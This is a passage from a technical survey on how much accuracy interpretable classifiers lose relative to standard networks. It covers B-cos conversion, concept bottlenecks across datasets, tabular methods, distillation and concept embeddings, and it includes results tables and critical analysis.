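Converting an ordinary trained network into a B-cos network, instead of training one from scratch, reduces the average accuracy gap from 2.5 points to 0.1. The improvement is largest for small transformers, which lose between 5 and 10 points when trained from scratch as B-cos networks. The same architecture does far better when it starts from ordinary weights, so most of their gap must come from training and not from limits on what a B-cos network can express.

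However, the standard networks had no further training, and the converted networks' additional training may account for some of their gains. A fairer baseline would be a standard network that keeps B = 1 and its biases and is trained for the same number of additional passes.

The strongest baseline in the table, ResNet-50 v2, also has the largest gap after conversion. It was 4.8 points more accurate than v1 before conversion but only 0.8 points more accurate afterwards, so most of the benefit of its better training disappeared. The additional training may be the cause, since it probably didn't match the elaborate recipe used for v2. Böhle and colleagues report that their strongest B-cos networks exceed 80% on ImageNet, and they trained some networks for 600 passes. Anyone converting a highly tuned network will therefore probably need to work on the training recipe.

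Removing the biases doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. In Arya and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, accuracy was 71.2% with biases and 71.5% without. They also showed the network grids of images from different classes and measured how much of the explanation for a class fell on the right image. This share rose from 47% with biases to 88% without. It was 21% for the same kind of explanation in the standard network.

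Accuracy is easier to compare than loss. Böhle and colleagues train with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes/no question, so the class probabilities need not add up to 1. To compare their network's cross-entropy with an ordinary network's, a builder has to convert both networks' scores to probabilities in the same way.

Arya and colleagues also converted a CLIP model by training it to reproduce the original's image features. They call its accuracy on new tasks competitive, and it came closer to the original CLIP than an alternative that puts a linear layer on a frozen B-cos network. *B-cos LM* (2025) extends the idea to pretrained language models, converting them for particular text tasks, and reports explanations as faithful as those of B-cos models trained from scratch, with much less training. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies B-cos units to networks that classify graphs.

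Built-in explanations may not always point to the right place in medical images. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) measured how well explanations overlapped with marked regions of X-rays. In one comparison, the overlap was 1.6% for the built-in B-cos explanation and 15.6% for Grad-CAM, a post-hoc heatmap, on an ordinary network. A modified B-cos network reached 4.6%. This measure may be unfair to B-cos explanations, which often consist of fine lines that fill little of a marked region. On a second measure, which appears to be the share of the explanation that falls inside the region, the modified network scored 16.2% and Grad-CAM scored 14.1%.

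### Classifiers that write their explanations

A multimodal language model, which takes images and text as input, can name the class of an image and justify the answer in words. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether asking for the justification changes the answer in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (May 2026). They gave four models one or five labelled example images for each of two to four classes, followed by a new image to classify. The images came from CIFAR-10, the Flowers and Pets datasets, and DTD, a collection of textures.

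Each model answered under five conditions. In the first, it gave only the label. The other four also required an explanation, in increasingly formal styles: a short text, a list of visible features, a set of if-then rules, and statements in description logic, a formal language for defining classes and recording facts about individual objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Requested output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Mean |
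|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Short text | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Features | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| Rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| Description logic | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone, because mean accuracy falls with every step towards more formal explanations. Most of that fall comes from one model. Out of 288 answers per model in each condition, Qwen had 35 fewer correct in the last condition than in the first, Gemma 6 fewer and Gemini 2 fewer, while Llama had one more. Without Qwen, mean accuracy would fall by 0.8 points instead of 3.7, which could easily be due to chance. The short text, the kind of explanation most users would ask for, lowered the mean by only 0.2 points.

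The drop also doesn't grow with the difficulty of the dataset. In Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues' figures, accuracy fell least on DTD, the hardest of the four datasets, from 85.8% to 82.6%, although they write that it declined most steeply there. It fell by 4.1 points on Pets, 3.8 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on Flowers. For comparison, giving the models five examples of each class instead of one raised accuracy by 7.0 points.

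A separate language model rated the explanations. Those in description logic scored 2.3 out of 5 for covering what the image showed, compared with 3.6 to 3.7 for the other formats. Qwen's description-logic explanations averaged 1.06, barely above the minimum. The format apparently caused problems for Qwen and may also have disrupted its choice of label. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that the models' training included too few examples of writing formal logic while classifying.

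The study tests prompting, not a trained explanation module. The models' weights stayed the same in all conditions, and nothing forces the label to depend on the written explanation, so the drop measures how much accuracy existing models lose when given a more demanding request. To measure the accuracy gap for a classifier trained to write explanations, a builder would train two copies of the same model on the same images, one to give only labels and the other to give labels with explanations.

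## How the gap changes from simple to complex datasets

Oikarinen and colleagues wrote that concept bottlenecks are often significantly less accurate than standard networks, "especially on more complex datasets". The claim is hard to check because a dataset can be complex in several ways that don't always occur together.

### What makes a dataset complex

A dataset can be more complex because it has more classes. CIFAR-10 has ten and ImageNet has 1,000. Classes can also be harder to tell apart. All 200 classes in CUB are birds, and some species differ only in small markings, while the classes in CIFAR-10 include ships and frogs. Inputs can also vary more within a class. A handwritten digit in MNIST sits in the centre of an empty background, but kitchens in Places365 contain different furniture and are photographed from different angles.

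We can measure a dataset's difficulty by the baseline's error rate. Datasets with more classes don't always produce more errors. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 24% of the images in ImageNet and 51% of those in Places365, although ImageNet has almost three times as many classes. Difficulty also depends on the backbone. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), a concept bottleneck on a vision transformer reached 69.7% accuracy on CUB and 78.1% on ImageNet. With DINOv2, a backbone that learned from unlabelled images, it reached 84.4% on CUB and 80.3% on ImageNet, so CUB became the easier of the two.

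Finally, coverage is how fully the available concepts, prototypes or rules describe the classes. In the earlier example with four bird species, "red wing" and "hooked bill" didn't distinguish species 3 from species 4. Coverage depends on the explanation as well as the dataset, so a builder can improve it without changing the images.

It is harder to choose concepts that tell all the classes apart when there are more classes. Ten yes/no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, enough in principle to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own. But every pair of classes must differ on at least one concept, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten classes to 19,900 with 200 and 499,500 with 1,000, so there are more distinctions a concept set can miss.

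### The ceiling effect

On a very easy dataset, almost every model scores about 99%, so a small accuracy gap is weak evidence of how the model will do on other datasets. On MNIST, SENN lost only 0.5 points and FLINT's interpreter 0.6. FashionMNIST has the same number of classes, images and pixels as MNIST, but SENN lost 6.2 points there and the interpreter 3.6.

When accuracy is close to 100%, the error ratio, which is the explained classifier's error rate divided by the baseline's, is more informative than the gap in percentage points. SENN made 1.45 times as many errors as the baseline on MNIST and 1.65 times as many on FashionMNIST, so by this measure it performed similarly on the two datasets. The gap in points looked negligible on MNIST because the baseline made so few errors.

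The accuracy gap on an easy dataset is small only if the explained classifier can also solve the task. L2X, which classified handwritten 3s and 8s from four patches, made 14 times as many errors as a network that saw the whole image. On the anomaly dataset, P2ExNet made about 30 times as many errors as its baseline. A large gap on an easy dataset is therefore a clear sign that the explanation module is too restrictive or badly trained, but a small gap is only weak evidence that it is neither.

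Harder datasets also tend to have more images for which the top two class scores are close. A change in the scores alters a prediction only if it is large enough to overcome the top class's lead over the runner-up. That lead is probably large for most MNIST digits, whereas many Places365 photographs could plausibly show either of two scenes, such as a living room or a hotel lobby. The same change in scores will therefore alter more predictions on Places365. Some of these alterations correct mistakes, which is one reason gaps on hard datasets can also be negative.

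### Label-free bottlenecks on five datasets

The label-free concept bottleneck is one of the few designs tested on datasets ranging from ten to 1,000 classes. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a version with a dense final layer as well as the sparse version discussed earlier, which lets us split the gap into two parts. The difference between the dense baseline and the dense concept classifier comes from the concept layer, and the rest comes from making the final layer sparse.

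| Dataset | Classes | Baseline errors (%) | Gap to dense baseline (points) | Error ratio, dense baseline | Error ratio, sparse baseline | Gap from concept layer (points) | Gap from sparsity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.2 | 2.40 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29.9 | 4.97 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 2.17 | 2.80 |
| CUB | 200 | 23.3 | 2.39 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 2.45 | −0.06 |
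| Places365 | 365 | 51.4 | 4.88 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 4.57 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 23.9 | 4.18 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 2.04 | 2.14 |

The gap hardly depends on the number of classes. It is the same on CUB as on CIFAR-10 and smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, and its rank correlation with the class count is only 0.1. The gap in points does tend to be larger on datasets where the baseline has a higher error rate (rank correlation 0.8), while the error ratio tends to be smaller (−0.7). Five datasets are too few to establish either trend, since a correlation as strong as 0.8, positive or negative, would arise by chance about one time in eight.

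Sparsity explains almost the whole gap on Places365 and none of it on CUB. The difference may come from the backbones. For CUB and ImageNet, the backbone had already learned the same classes, so its features probably match them, and a few features per class are enough. For the other three datasets, the backbone was trained on a different task. Consistent with this, a sparse final layer lowered the plain networks' accuracy by 0.7 points on CUB and 1.8 on ImageNet, but by 5.8 to 11.8 points on the other three.

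The concept layer causes its largest loss on CUB, which also has the fewest concepts per class. Oikarinen and colleagues used 211 concepts for its 200 species, but 128 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. On Places365, they used 2,202 concepts for 2,048 backbone features. Srivastava and colleagues proved that this is enough to match any linear classifier, so the small loss of 0.31 points isn't evidence that the concepts describe scenes well. The ImageNet model also has more concepts than features, so its two-point loss probably comes from training.

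### Recent bottlenecks with stronger backbones

The gap can vary even on a single dataset, where the classes stay the same. Tapli and colleagues trained concept classifiers for ImageNet100 on four backbones, with distillation from a linear probe. They took the target concept scores from a model that matches images with text, and the table compares two such models, SAIL and SigLIP.

| Backbone | Linear probe (%) | Gap with SAIL scores (points) | Gap with SigLIP scores (points) |
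|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 5.74 | 1.18 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 3.44 | 0.98 |
| Franca | 94.10 | 5.70 | 0.42 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 3.00 | 0.42 |

Changing the source of the concept scores affects the gap more than changing the backbone does. The gaps are smaller with SigLIP, but its scores may not describe the images better. Tapli and colleagues used entropy to measure how strongly a few concepts stand out in each image, with lower entropy meaning they stand out more. With SAIL, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for terms from Roman law. With SigLIP, it was 4.49 and 4.53, so this measure barely distinguished relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. SigLIP's scores may help the classifier by carrying class information that has little to do with the concepts' names.

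Tapli and colleagues also used the Perception Encoder on CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet, but they report no linear probe for those models, so their results don't show how large the gap is.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) lets the difficulty of the dataset determine the number of concepts. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the backbone's features from a long list of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit is a candidate concept. The method adds units one at a time, choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining error in reproducing the output of the baseline, a small network on the same frozen backbone.

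Averaged over six image datasets, the concept classifier was 0.4 points less accurate than the baseline and used 145 concepts. All accuracies here are balanced, meaning every class counts equally. The classifier beat the baseline on Flowers, which has 102 classes, and came within two points of it on a dataset with ten dog breeds and another with seven kinds of skin lesion. The skin-lesion dataset has the fewest classes of the six but required the most concepts. The classifier needed 135 to reach 90% of its final accuracy there, compared with 27 or fewer on three datasets of ten or 20 everyday classes. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to hard, unevenly sized classes and a weak baseline.

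They found almost no gap on text either. The gap was 0.18 points on AG News, where the baseline scored 90.5%, and 0.02 points on PubMed-20k, a dataset of sentences from medical abstracts, where the baseline scored 76.1%. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. The concept classifier was also 16 points more accurate on PubMed-20k than a second baseline, a language model that received no training for the task. But that model scored only 28%, so the difference mainly reflects how weak it was.

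### Tabular data

In *XNNTab*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) also use a sparse autoencoder, but on a neural network for tabular data. They train an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP), decompose its last hidden layer into sparse units, and retrain the output layer to predict the class from those units. A separate program describes each unit with a rule such as "age at most 20.5 and at most 24.5 working hours a week". The table gives macro F1 in per cent and, in the last column, the average number of units active in one prediction.

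| Dataset | Rows | MLP | XNNTab | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1,000 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 70.1 | 19 |
| Car | 1,728 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 35.8 | 27 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 3 |
| Gesture | 9,873 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 22.4 | 32 |
| Churn | 10,000 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 60.1 | 33 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 79.6 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 78.2 | 29 |
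| Covertype | 581,012 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 94.2 | 47.6 | 115 |

XNNTab scores at most 0.1 points below the MLP on every dataset. It trails XGBoost by 1.9 points on average and by 6.4 on Covertype. Most of the Covertype gap isn't due to the built-in explanation, because the plain MLP trails XGBoost by even more. Someone who chooses XNNTab over XGBoost still loses those points.

On Covertype, the complexity lengthens the explanation instead of lowering the accuracy. A prediction involves 115 active units on average, far too many for most users to read, compared with about three on Spambase. The rules are also only approximate. On Adult, the rules that Elhadri and colleagues list each cover between 24% and 82% of the training rows that strongly activate the corresponding unit. XNNTab predicts from the units, not the rules, so its score doesn't show how well the rules explain it.

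A dataset can be simple for one kind of explanation and hard for another. On Car, which has only 1,728 rows, logistic regression scores 35.8% and a decision tree scores 93.2%. The classes evidently depend on combinations of features, which a tree can express but the weighted sum in logistic regression can't.

Elhadri and colleagues also list the published accuracies of recent neural networks for tabular data. XNNTab's accuracy is two points below TabR's on Adult and 0.8 points below it on Covertype. These differences are only a rough guide, because the published figures come from different data splits.

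*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods, seven of them on 79 classification datasets. It had no black-box baseline, so its results can't be used to calculate an accuracy gap. They also can't be used to test the effect of class count, because every classification dataset has two classes.

Performance in the benchmark was hard to predict from a dataset's properties. Billa and colleagues measured size, number of features, class balance and how much the classes overlap, then trained a model to predict each dataset's average score from these measures. The model explained 64% of the variation in regression tasks but only 28% in classification. The measures were also nearly useless for predicting which of two classifiers would do better. Anyone building a classifier therefore has to measure the gap on their own dataset.

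### The gap across methods

The next table lists image classifier results from earlier sections. The baselines differ between methods, so only rows for the same method are comparable, and even those sometimes come from different networks. Two ProtoPNet rows show only the accuracy gap.

| Method | Dataset | Classes | Baseline (%) | Explained (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
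| SENN | MNIST | 10 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| SENN | FashionMNIST | 10 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 6.2 | 1.65 |
| FLINT's interpreter | MNIST | 10 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 0.6 | 1.55 |
| FLINT's interpreter | FashionMNIST | 10 | 90.4 | 86.8 | 3.6 | 1.38 |
| FLINT's interpreter | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| FLINT's interpreter | QuickDraw | 10 | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | 0.99 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | aPY | 32 | 86.6 | 79.7 | 6.9 | 1.51 |
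| Joint concept bottleneck | AwA2 | 50 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Joint concept bottleneck | CUB | 200 | 91.9 | 70.8 | 21.1 | 3.60 |
| CBM-Suite, no distillation | ImageNet100 | 100 | 91.3 | 82.3 | 9.0 | 2.04 |
| CBM-Suite, no distillation | Places365 | 365 | 47.3 | 33.6 | 13.7 | 1.26 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | | | −0.1 | |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | | | 5.5 | |
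| ProtoPNet, ResNet-101 | Stanford Cars | 196 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 3.4 | 1.34 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-101 | CUB | 200 | 81.5 | 77.3 | 4.2 | 1.23 |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB | 200 | 84.2 | 85.6 | −1.4 | 0.91 |
| OPAL, ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 0.6 | 1.03 |
| QPM | Stanford Cars | 196 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 1.04 |
| QPM | CUB | 200 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 1.5 | 1.11 |
| QPM | ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.1 | 74.2 | 1.9 | 1.08 |
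| Bounded logit attention | Cats and dogs | 2 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| Bounded logit attention | Dog breeds | 120 | 83.6 | 82.3 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| B-cos, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| B-cos, from scratch | ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 0.2 | 1.01 |

Comparisons between datasets suggest at most a weak link between class count and the gap in points, and none with the error ratio. We compared every pair of datasets with different class counts on which the same method was tested, including the label-free series but leaving out Stanford Cars against CUB, which differ by only four classes. The dataset with more classes has the larger gap in 15 of the 24 pairs, but the larger error ratio in only seven of the 19 pairs where both ratios are known. The pairs overlap, so this isn't a formal significance test. FLINT's interpreter also has gaps ranging from −0.1 to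 3.6 points across four datasets that all have ten classes.

### Evidence for coverage

Changing the concepts while keeping the dataset fixed gives the clearest evidence that coverage matters. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced concepts suggested by a language model with concepts from ConceptNet, a database of relations between common words and phrases. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.5 points on four datasets, but on CUB it fell from 74.31% to 2.19%. ConceptNet has no useful concepts for a name like "Groove billed Ani". The concept layer is linear and would still work with many irrelevant concepts, so accuracy probably collapsed because hardly any concepts were left. When Tapli and colleagues gave a nonlinear concept layer random strings of letters as concepts, accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by roughly 25 points.

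Some missing concepts are hard to put into words. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their ImageNet model had classified a barn spider as a European garden spider because no concept separated the two. They suggest that telling some snake species apart may also require patterns too fine to describe easily. Input selection has a similar problem when only a few words remain. This is probably why FRESH's gap was much larger on single review sentences than on full reviews, although both tasks have two classes.

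Adding classes to a dataset while keeping its concepts fixed could separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their similarity. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) describes an experiment that adds five or ten classes to a ten-class dataset and keeps its 18 concepts. Predictions were generally more stable under disturbances to the input when the added classes were unlike the original ones. The experiment did not measure accuracy, but the same design would work for measuring the accuracy gap.

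Concept coverage doesn't explain every gap. The joint bottleneck has the largest gap in the table on CUB, yet the 112 concepts there describe the species almost completely, since correcting 32 of them was enough for 98.5% accuracy in the Matryoshka experiments. The gap therefore comes from difficulty in recognising the concepts in the photograph and learning to use them, rather than from a lack of suitable concepts. This fits the bottleneck's improvement with longer training.

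The opposite exception is a concept classifier with no gap on any dataset. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model outperforms both a linear probe and a fine-tuned version of the same CLIP backbone, on datasets ranging from CIFAR-10 to birds and aircraft. The model has an advantage over the probe because it learns which patches of the image to attend to for each concept, while the probe gets only one list of features for the whole image. Its training also raises the scores of all concepts listed for an image's class, whether or not they are visible in that image. To show that the concepts themselves lose no accuracy, Zhong and colleagues would need a baseline with the same attention layer but no concepts.

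## Design choices that narrow the gap

A builder can rarely make the dataset easier but can change the classifier. Some changes, such as a better backbone or better training, can raise accuracy without changing the kind of explanation the user sees. Others make the explanation longer or let the class prediction depend on information that the explanation doesn't show. It makes sense to start with the changes that affect the explanation least and go further only if the gap is still too large.

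### The backbone and the concept scorer

In CBM-Suite, a builder can change the backbone or the concept scorer, which supplies the target scores for the concept layer, without changing the list of concepts. Tapli and colleagues tried four backbones and four scorers on ImageNet100, including the two scorers compared earlier. The last four columns, one for each scorer, give the accuracy gap in percentage points between the model and a linear probe on the same backbone.

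| Backbone | Linear probe (%) | SAIL | FLAIR | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 5.74 | 4.30 | 2.14 | 1.18 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 3.44 | 3.04 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Franca | 94.10 | 5.70 | 4.02 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

In the full table from Tapli and colleagues, the scorer affects the gap more than the backbone does. Averaged over the four backbones, the gap is 0.75 points with SigLIP and 4.47 with SAIL. Averaged over the four scorers, it ranges only from 1.7 points with the Perception Encoder to 3.3 with ResNet-50. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the scorer, which is true of accuracy but not of the gap.

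A stronger backbone also reduces the gap more than it reduces the error ratio. With SigLIP, the concept classifier makes 1.14 times as many errors as the probe on ResNet-50 and 1.12 times as many on the Perception Encoder. The user still benefits, because the concept classifier's error rate falls from 9.9% to 3.9%.

Changing the scorer may affect what the explanation means. CLIP and FLAIR are no better than SigLIP at distinguishing relevant concepts from Roman law terms on Tapli and colleagues' entropy measure. CLIP's entropy on ImageNet100 is 4.48 for both lists, and FLAIR's is slightly higher for the relevant concepts. Only SAIL clearly separates the two lists, and it has the largest gaps. Before accepting a new scorer, a builder should compare a sample of its scores with human labels, as Panousis and Marcos did for CLIP.

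### Distillation from the baseline

In distillation, the explained classifier is trained on the baseline's class probabilities as well as the correct labels. The probabilities might include information that a label lacks, such as that a swamp sparrow was a plausible answer for a photograph of a song sparrow and a gull was not.

Tapli and colleagues use the linear probe as the teacher. They first train the concept layer, then train the final layer on its scores with a loss that, in the usual notation for distillation, is

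α · (L_pred + R) + β · T² · D(p_T ‖ q_T).

R penalizes the final layer's weights to keep explanations short. D is the divergence between the teacher's probabilities p_T and the concept classifier's probabilities q_T, and it is zero only when they are equal. Both sets come from scores divided by a temperature T, as in temperature scaling. For example, class scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. The higher temperature gives the lower-scoring classes more influence on training. It also shrinks the gradients, and the factor T² compensates for this.

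Tapli and colleagues used α = 1 and T = 2 on both datasets below, with β = 1 on ImageNet100 and β = 2 on Places365. The accuracies are averages over ten runs with ResNet-50 and SAIL.

| Dataset | Without distillation (%) | With distillation (%) | Linear probe (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27 | 85.47 | 91.30 | 35% |
| Places365 | 33.64 | 35.44 | 47.33 | 13% |

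Distillation helps on both datasets but leaves most of the gap. It may help less on Places365 because the teacher there is wrong more than half the time. Or the concept scores may lack information about the scenes, which a better-trained final layer can't restore.

The concept scores stay the same, because only the final layer learns from the teacher. But the explanation may become longer. The penalty R has the same strength in both versions, so it has less influence once the loss has a second term that rewards good predictions. Part of the gain may therefore come from a less sparse final layer. A builder can check this by counting the concepts per class with and without distillation, and retune R if the counts differ.

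A separate ablation on ImageNet100 shows how distillation interacts with the form of the concept layer.

| Concept layer | Without distillation (%) | With distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96 | 90.37 |
| Nonlinear | 82.27 | 85.56 |

With a linear concept layer, distillation closes 72% of the gap and leaves the classifier only 0.9 points below the probe. This result is less useful than it looks because, as Srivastava and colleagues proved, a large linear concept layer can copy the probe whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues' linear models exceeded 85% accuracy even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. The nonlinear layer loses about five points but makes accuracy depend on the concept list. Tapli and colleagues caution that even their distilled nonlinear models need checks for leakage.

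Distillation can also go from an interpretable model to a black box. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, fit a concept model to a network's predictions for classes that the network often confuses. They remove the concepts that contribute most to errors, then train the network to match the corrected concept model. The network's accuracy rose by up to 2.64 points, but it is still a black box, so the method mainly provides a stronger baseline for builders who need a built-in explanation.

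### Starting weights, schedules and loss weights

Arya and colleagues' B-cos conversions suggest that starting from a trained network is often the least compute-intensive way to reduce an accuracy gap that comes from training. Adding the explanation's constraints in stages, as FLINT and QPM do, can also help.

The weight of the explanation loss also needs tuning. Small changes may make little difference, as with ViaSHAP, so a builder can try weights spaced by factors of three or ten, measure accuracy and explanation quality at each, and choose the largest weight that keeps accuracy acceptable. Choosing by accuracy alone tends to favour weights too small for the explanation loss to have much effect.

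Longer training is also worth trying, since it closed much of the joint bottleneck's gap on CUB. The builder should then recheck the concept scores in case leakage has increased.

### More concepts and weaker sparsity

If the gap remains, the mildest compromise is to make the explanation longer. The user can still inspect a name or an example for every item, but has more items to read. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) varied the number of concepts in a bottleneck and averaged accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. Accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped rising at 300.

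In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), increasing the number of effective concepts from 30 to 50, 100 and then all concepts raised accuracy only slightly on five datasets, with the largest improvement on Places365. Accuracy differs much more with explanation length when explanations are very short, as with the Matryoshka model's smallest bottlenecks and OPAL's single prototype per class on CUB. A builder who starts with a very short explanation should test a few longer ones, but has little reason to go to hundreds of items per class.

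Which concepts to add matters as well. In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues compute the part of the teacher's output that the concepts chosen so far can't predict, called the residual R. They then give each candidate concept j the score

‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖,

where c_j lists how active the concept is in each training input. The score is high when the concept is active on the inputs where the current classifier differs most from the teacher, and in a consistent direction. To avoid scoring thousands of candidates, the method considers only concepts that are active in regions the teacher relies on and the concept classifier overlooks.

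AnyBottle also lets the length of the explanation vary between inputs. At each training step, it keeps only the first l concepts selected, with l drawn at random, so the classifier learns to work with any number of them. In use, it can add concepts one at a time and stop once its confidence in the top class exceeds a threshold. Harder images therefore get longer explanations. How well this works depends on how well the confidence is calibrated, since an overconfident classifier stops too early.

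### Joint training and information from the whole image

Joint training made Koh and colleagues' bottleneck more accurate on CUB than sequential training did, but it can also increase leakage. The backbone can have a similar effect without joint training. In a deep network, a feature's receptive field (the region of the image that can influence it) often covers most of the photograph, so the score for "red wing" can depend on the bird's head or the background. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* by replacing the usual ResNet-50 with a BagNet, whose features each depend on one small patch. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the species from the concept scores. Its accuracy was 72% with the ResNet-50 and 43% with the BagNet. Joint training raised the BagNet figure but made the concept predictions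 less accurate.

Letting a concept score use the whole image loosens the explanation, although a builder who picks a standard backbone may not think of this as a choice. It can be harmless, because a wing may be easier to recognise when its surroundings are visible. But if users will take "red wing" to mean that the classifier based the score on the wing itself, a smaller receptive field may be worth some loss of accuracy.

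### Concept embeddings

A bottleneck with 112 single scores passes 112 numbers to its final layer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each score with a vector, called an embedding. For every concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". A scoring layer uses both to estimate the probability p that the concept is present, and the final layer receives the mixture

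p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻.

For example, if v⁺ = (3, 1), v⁻ = (−1, 0) and p = 0.9, the mixture is (2.6, 0.9). A user who knows the concept is present can set p to 1, which changes the mixture to (3, 1). Training minimises the class loss plus a weighted concept loss, as in a joint bottleneck. It also randomly replaces p with the true label, with probability 0.25 for each concept, so that the final layer learns to respond to corrections.

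Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared embeddings with single scores and with a side channel, which adds unlabelled units to the concept scores. The network without concepts has the same layers as the side-channel model but no concept loss. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over five runs.

| Task | No concepts | Yes/no scores | Graded scores | Graded scores and side channel | Embeddings |
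|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

In the XOR task, the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear final layer can't compute this rule from one score per concept. Embeddings solve the problem, and so would a small nonlinear final layer, which would still base the prediction on the two scores alone.

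The Dot task is different because its concepts don't determine the class. Each input encodes two random arrows in a plane, and the class is whether the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The two concepts indicate which side of a fixed line each arrow is on. Two arrows on the same side are within 90 degrees of each other three times out of four, so the best possible classifier using only the concepts would reach 75%. Embeddings reach 97.1%, so at least 22 points come from information that the yes/no concepts don't contain.

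On CUB, embeddings beat the network without concepts by 3.7 points. The two networks have matched capacity, but the baseline is weak. Koh and colleagues' standard network was nine points more accurate than this baseline, though it used a different backbone. The result shows that embeddings can remove the gap in this setting, but it does not show that they would beat a well-trained baseline.

On CelebA, the side channel does almost as well as the embeddings, and both beat the baseline by more than three points. The classes are combinations of eight facial attributes, six of which serve as concepts. The concept labels therefore split the 256-class task into simpler parts, which probably explains why training on them helps.

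Embeddings are useful when concept labels are scarce. With a random quarter of CUB's concepts, the embedding model still reached 76.8% accuracy. Vectors of 8 to 16 numbers were enough, and training took less than 10% longer per pass on the two image datasets. But if accuracy hardly changes when three quarters of the concepts are removed, much of it may not depend on the concepts the user sees. With 16 numbers per concept, the final layer on CUB receives 1,792 numbers, while the explanation shows only 112 probabilities. Saralajew and colleagues found that those probabilities weren't enough to reconstruct the model's predictions.

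Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own measure of explanation quality is inconclusive. They group images by their concept vectors and check whether the images in each group share a concept label. On CUB, the network with embeddings got 86.1 out of 100 and the one with graded scores got 80.8, but the network without concepts got 82.1. They suggest that a network can do well on this measure just by grouping images by species, because many CUB concepts belong to particular species.

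### Side channels and how to limit them

A side channel weakens the explanation the most, because it adds a path from the image to the class with no concept labels. It can recover nearly all the accuracy that an incomplete concept set loses. But correcting the concepts had little effect in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' side-channel models, which suggests that the unlabelled units largely determined the class.

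Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all such designs with one formula. A network computes the concepts c and the side channel z from the input x, and a final part predicts the class y from both:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. The formula also covers embedding models, with the two vectors for each concept as z.

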